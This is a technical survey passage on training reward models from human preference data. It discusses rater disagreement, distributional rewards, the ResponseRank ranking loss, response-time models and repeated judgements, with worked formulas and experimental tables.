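A reward model trained on soft labels still gives each response a single score, which can't show whether raters are mildly divided or strongly opposed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Diverging Preferences*, using MultiPref, where four raters judge each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, where three to five raters score both responses from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about the better response and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. In samples they examined by hand, factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced more than three-quarters of the disagreements. Errors in the responses contributed to 14 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

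If score gaps reflected agreement, diverging pairs would have smaller gaps than pairs on which raters agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random diverging pair as more divided than a random agreed pair. Random guessing would score 0.5. Gaps from a Bradley–Terry model trained on every rater's label scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, so a small gap did not indicate disagreement. Their selection rule may explain part of this result, since it excludes divided pairs on which every preference was slight, and those probably have some of the smallest gaps. But the test does cover pairs on which raters feel strongly and disagree, the ones a developer would most want to detect.

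Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve, which they divide into the five labels raters can give. A difference above 1.5 means "significantly better", one between 0.5 and 1.5 means "slightly better", and one within 0.5 of zero is a tie. Training makes the predicted proportions of the labels match the observed ones. The table shows two invented pairs with the same average difference of 1.

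| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 16% | 43% |
| A slightly better | 68% | 13% |
| Tie | 16% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 0.1% | 11% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 20% |

The grades make this possible because their cut-offs, at 0.5 and 1.5, set the scale. An earlier version, from the *Distributional Preference Learning* work on the Borda count, used only the winner of each comparison, which determines the difference in means only relative to the spread. Plain Bradley–Terry avoids this problem by assuming that every pair has the same spread. An appendix to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a model of random rewards by assuming that the difference between two rewards follows a logistic distribution with a fixed spread, centred on the difference in scores.

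When trained with grades, Zhang and colleagues' model reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual preferences as accurately as Bradley–Terry did. The older version reached 0.55 and 0.57 and predicted preferences much less accurately. An AUROC of about 0.6 is useful for flagging doubtful pairs but too low for measuring how divided people are on a given pair. The predicted variance also mixes lasting disagreement between raters with each rater's own noise.

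### How ResponseRank works

The methods so far convert agreement or grades into numbers, which requires knowing how much strength a given vote represents. *ResponseRank* uses only the order of preference strengths. It assumes that a signal such as response time or agreement can show which of two preferences is stronger, at least among comparisons made under similar conditions, even if nobody knows by how much. The method has four steps.

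1. Sort the comparisons into strata, which are groups within which the signal means the same thing. With response times, a stratum might hold one rater's comparisons of texts of similar length, so that a fast reader's times never compete with a slow reader's.
2. Within each stratum, rank the comparisons from strongest to weakest. The quickest decision comes first, or the one with the highest agreement.
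3. Add an imaginary comparison, the anchor, at the bottom of the ranking, with a score gap fixed at zero.
4. Train the reward model to make the whole ranking probable under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings.

Plackett–Luce builds a ranking from the top, choosing each item from those that remain with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Here the items are comparisons, and the score of a comparison is d, the gap between its chosen and rejected responses. For three comparisons with gaps d₁, d₂ and d₃, the probability of the ranking is

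e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + e^d₃ + 1) × e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + e^d₃ + 1) × e^d₃ / (e^d₃ + 1),

where each 1 is the anchor's e⁰. The loss is minus the logarithm of this. If the model's gaps are 2, 1 and 0.5, in the right order, the loss is 1.70. If it gives the strongest comparison a gap of 1 and the second a gap of 2, the loss rises to 2.33. The Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases. Because every real comparison ranks above the anchor, the loss also penalises negative gaps, which would put the rejected response ahead. A stratum with a single comparison leaves only the last factor, which is the Bradley–Terry probability, so the method can mix pairs that have a strength signal with pairs that don't.

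The ranking doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps. Doubling all three gaps in the example lowers the loss from 1.70 to 0.91, so here too regularisation and similarity between pairs have to determine the sizes. Kaufmann and colleagues appeal to Suppes and Winet's theorem that, with a rich enough set of options, the order of utility differences determines the utilities up to the choice of zero point and unit. The theorem applies to the true order, which a noisy signal only approximates.

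In simulations with raters who differed in speed, the method recovered preference strength better than ordinary training. The table gives the average distance correlation over 100 runs. "Drift diffusion" is a psychological model that generates choices and response times together.

| Training method | Choices always correct | Bradley–Terry choices | Drift diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
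| ResponseRank | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| ResponseRank without strata | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Ranking all the raters' times together did more harm than ignoring the times. This is the problem of unequal noise scales in another form.

### Results on MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref to train reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. To imitate an ordinary dataset, they drew one of the four labels at random for each pair and used the other information only to rank the comparisons. They repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds, each with its own split of the data. They tested the models mainly on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that uses prompts from outside the dataset to measure whether reward models score good responses above bad ones.

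| Method and signal | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, three passes through the data | 52.6% | 78.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, two passes | 51.1% | 77.8% |
| ResponseRank, agreement | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| ResponseRank, random order | 47.7% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank, response time | 47.2% | 74.0% |

The reward model trained using agreement among the four raters scored 3.0 points higher than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2 (standard error about 0.65), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength ("clear" or "slight") improved the score by 0.6 points, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.41). Ranking by response time did no better than a random order.

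Using fewer pairs does not reduce the number of labels needed, because the agreement signal requires four judgements of every pair, whereas the Bradley–Terry baseline used one. Two soft-label versions of Bradley–Terry offer a fairer comparison because they used all four judgements. One changed the RewardBench 2 score by +0.5 points and the other by −0.4, and neither change was significant. The ranking loss therefore seems to make better use of the same votes than soft labels do, at least on this dataset.

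"Agreement" here also depends on how strong each annotator's preference is. Each clear preference counts 1 and each slight one counts 0.5, with opposite signs for the two responses, and the score is the total divided by four. Four slight preferences for A therefore give 0.5, and so do three clear preferences for A and one clear preference for B. The first case looks like a weak preference that everyone shares, and the second like a strong preference with one dissenter. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried weights of 0.25 and 0.75 for slight preferences and found little difference, which suggests that which response annotators chose affects the results more than whether they marked the preference as clear or slight.

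### Reliable labels or strong preferences

High agreement might help because it marks strong preferences, as the method assumes, or because it marks labels that are likely to be right. Suppose every preference in a dataset is equally strong, but half the pairs are easy to judge and half are hard. Four raters judge each pair independently, and each picks the better response 95 per cent of the time on easy pairs and 65 per cent on hard ones. A randomly drawn label is then right 80 per cent of the time overall, 98.5 per cent of the time on unanimous pairs, and 61 per cent of the time on divided pairs. A training method that gave more weight to the unanimous pairs would learn from more accurate labels, even though the preferences are all equally strong.

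ResponseRank gives more weight to comparisons with stronger preferences. When the reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses are all zero, as they roughly are at the start of training, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes every gap upwards with a force of 0.5. In a ResponseRank ranking of four comparisons plus the anchor, the forces are 0.80, 0.55, 0.22 and −0.28, from the strongest comparison to the weakest. The first training step therefore pushes the weakest comparison against its own label. When rater agreement is the signal of strength, this comparison has the most divided raters, and its label is the most likely to be wrong. Rankings in the main experiment averaged 4.6 comparisons, so this example is typical.

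The random-order control rules out the alternative explanation that the ranking loss helps regardless of the order, perhaps by preventing overfitting. There was some sign of such an effect on held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, where random rankings reached 72.2 per cent accuracy against 70.9 for Bradley–Terry with the same three passes, though two passes of Bradley–Terry reached 74.2. But random rankings lost 4.9 points on RewardBench 2, so the order must contain information that transfers to new prompts. Shuffling the order destroys information about both reliability and strength, however, so the control can't show which produced the gain.

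The failure of soft labels doesn't settle whether reliability is the whole story either. If it were, one might expect soft labels to help, because they reduce the influence of divided pairs. The starting force is 0.5 for a unanimous vote of clear preferences, 0.25 for a 3–1 vote and zero for a 2–2 vote. But soft labels also convey strength by setting a definite target for each gap, so they should also have helped if strength mattered.

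Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations show that information about preference strength can improve accuracy even when it doesn't help identify the more reliable labels. ResponseRank raised accuracy from 77.7 to 82.1 per cent in the version where the better item always won, so that no label was wrong. But the simulated response times were designed to follow the true utility differences. It is disputed whether agreement among MultiPref's raters follows utility differences in a similar way. The phone-plan experiments give a reason for doubt, because consistency in them followed the ease of the comparison when the stakes were equal.

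A developer could separate the two explanations using arithmetic, programming and factual questions, whose answers can be checked. The developer would correct every wrong label but keep the original agreement scores. If ResponseRank then lost its lead over Bradley–Terry, the lead had come from reliability. If some of the lead remained, the agreement scores would have to contain information about more than reliability. Runs with different seeds varied by about 2.5 points, so detecting a loss of half the original gain would take roughly 44 runs of each method.

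The remaining gain might still reflect how easy the responses are to compare rather than how much the difference matters, so the experiment needs a second test that depends on preference strength. Raters could choose between improvements on different prompts, and the developer could check which reward model's score gaps better predict those choices. RewardBench 2 can't measure this because it mostly counts how often the better response scores higher. The distance correlation can't measure it without true utilities. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest approximating those utilities with a Bradley–Terry model trained on much more data, but that would assume that how often raters prefer a response reflects how strongly they prefer it, which is what the test is meant to examine.

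The ResponseRank experiments with simulated robots and driving don't test whether strength signals are reliable, because both the labels and the strengths were computed from exact returns. With no added noise, the agent trained on ResponseRank's rewards did better in three of four environments by the end of training. Most of the differences were within the margins of error over five runs, so they are only weak evidence that knowing preference strength improves the trained policy.

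### Response times as training data

Response times failed on MultiPref, but the theoretical case for them is strong because they still vary with preference strength when choices are nearly all the same. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Shen Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who skips nearly every product but may be quickest to skip the ones she most dislikes.

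They use a simple drift-diffusion model. Evidence about the two options builds up over time, with random fluctuations, and drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the utility difference d. The person decides when the evidence reaches a barrier at a distance a on either side of the starting point. The model implies

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad)),

average decision time = (a / d) × tanh(ad),

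where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model. With a = 1, the two measures behave very differently.

| Utility difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 99.99999% | 0.125 |

Beyond a difference of 2, choices barely change, but response time halves whenever the difference doubles. If a choice of A is coded as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals d/a. Shen Li and colleagues calculate this ratio from repeated presentations of the same pair and fit utilities to it by linear regression. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times led to fewer mistakes about which option a person liked best. The benefit came mainly from strong preferences,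 and response times added little for weak ones.

The barrier a represents a rater's caution, and raising it increases the log-odds of her choices but lowers her ratio of choice to time. Suppose two raters both have a utility difference d of 1, with barriers of 1 and 2. The rater with the higher barrier is slower and more consistent. She seems to care twice as much as the other rater if we compare their log-odds (4 against 2), but half as much if we compare their ratios of choice to time (0.5 against 1). Multiplying half the log-odds by the ratio cancels the barrier, giving ad × d/a = d², which is 1 for both raters. If the model is right, using times and choices together can therefore remove one source of unequal noise scales, although the utilities are still in units of the noise in each rater's evidence.

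A developer who has seen each pair once can't average anything. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapt the method to this case. They first train an ordinary reward model to get a rough difference r₀ for each pair, and a second model to predict the average decision time t. They then fit the final difference r by minimising the average of

(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²,

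where Y is the choice, coded as +1 or −1, and T is the observed time. The middle term protects the result against mistakes in t. The error that remains is

(true average time − t) × (true difference − r₀) / t,

which is a product of two errors and so is small if both are moderate. For example, suppose the true difference is 2, the first model puts it at 1.6, and the predicted time is 10 per cent too long. The final estimate is 1.96. Without the correction term it would be 1.82.

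Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the variance of ordinary Bradley–Terry estimates grows exponentially with preference strength, while the variance of their method's estimates grows much more slowly. Their method also did better on synthetic and partly synthetic tests, including one on image preferences. They assume that all raters share one reward function, apart from differences that the features capture, and that the developer knows how long people take to perceive the options before they start deciding.

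That last assumption is reasonable for pictures but doubtful for text. If reading two answers takes a minute and deciding takes two seconds, a 10 per cent error in the estimated reading time is three times as long as the decision. The problem shows up in MultiPref, where the typical within-rater rank correlation between response time and text length was +0.47. The correlation between response time and agreement was only −0.08, and it weakened to −0.05 when Kaufmann and colleagues compared texts of similar length. MultiPref's recorded times also include the time raters spent grading their preferences and giving reasons. A developer who wants to use response times should probably record when the rater finishes reading, and collect the choice before asking anything else.

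### Repeated judgements from the same rater

Having an annotator judge the same item twice is the most direct way to measure inconsistency, but no published reward model seems to use these repeated judgments to measure preference strength. Two recent studies of chatbot answers collected them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeated similarity rating was within one point of the original on the five-point scale, while ratings from two different annotators were that close 78 to 84 per cent of the time.

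*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected preferences and found in a retest that raters stood by "much better" verdicts more often than "slightly better" ones. The researchers kept the 75 repeats out of training. Because the slight preferences were so inconsistent, they also dropped those and used only the clear ones, which left 291 pairs. Their reward model predicted 72.8 per cent of these, compared with 59.6 per cent for a language model acting as judge. If raters choose the same way about 85 per cent of the time on such pairs, as the retest suggests, even a perfect model couldn't get much beyond 85 per cent.

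Discarding slight preferences probably removes most near-ties, which leaves little in the training data to keep any of the model's reward gaps small. The consistency score in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* averages over all the items a rater repeats, so it can identify careless raters but not the near-ties among a careful rater's preferences.

ResponseRank could use repeats without any change to the loss, by ranking comparisons on which a rater repeated her verdict above those on which she reversed it. With only one repeat per comparison, this would be a noisy signal of preference strength. In the memory study, two-thirds of the verdicts that raters repeated had been "much better", compared with half of those they didn't repeat. When a repeated verdict and a reversed one differ in stated strength, the repeated one is therefore stronger only two-thirds of the time. Kaufmann and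 colleagues found that ResponseRank did worse than Bradley–Terry when they shuffled half of the agreement scores, which by a rough calculation leaves about 70 per cent of comparisons in the right order. Rankings of only two comparisons were more robust to this noise, but a developer would probably still need several repeats of each comparison before the ranking helped.
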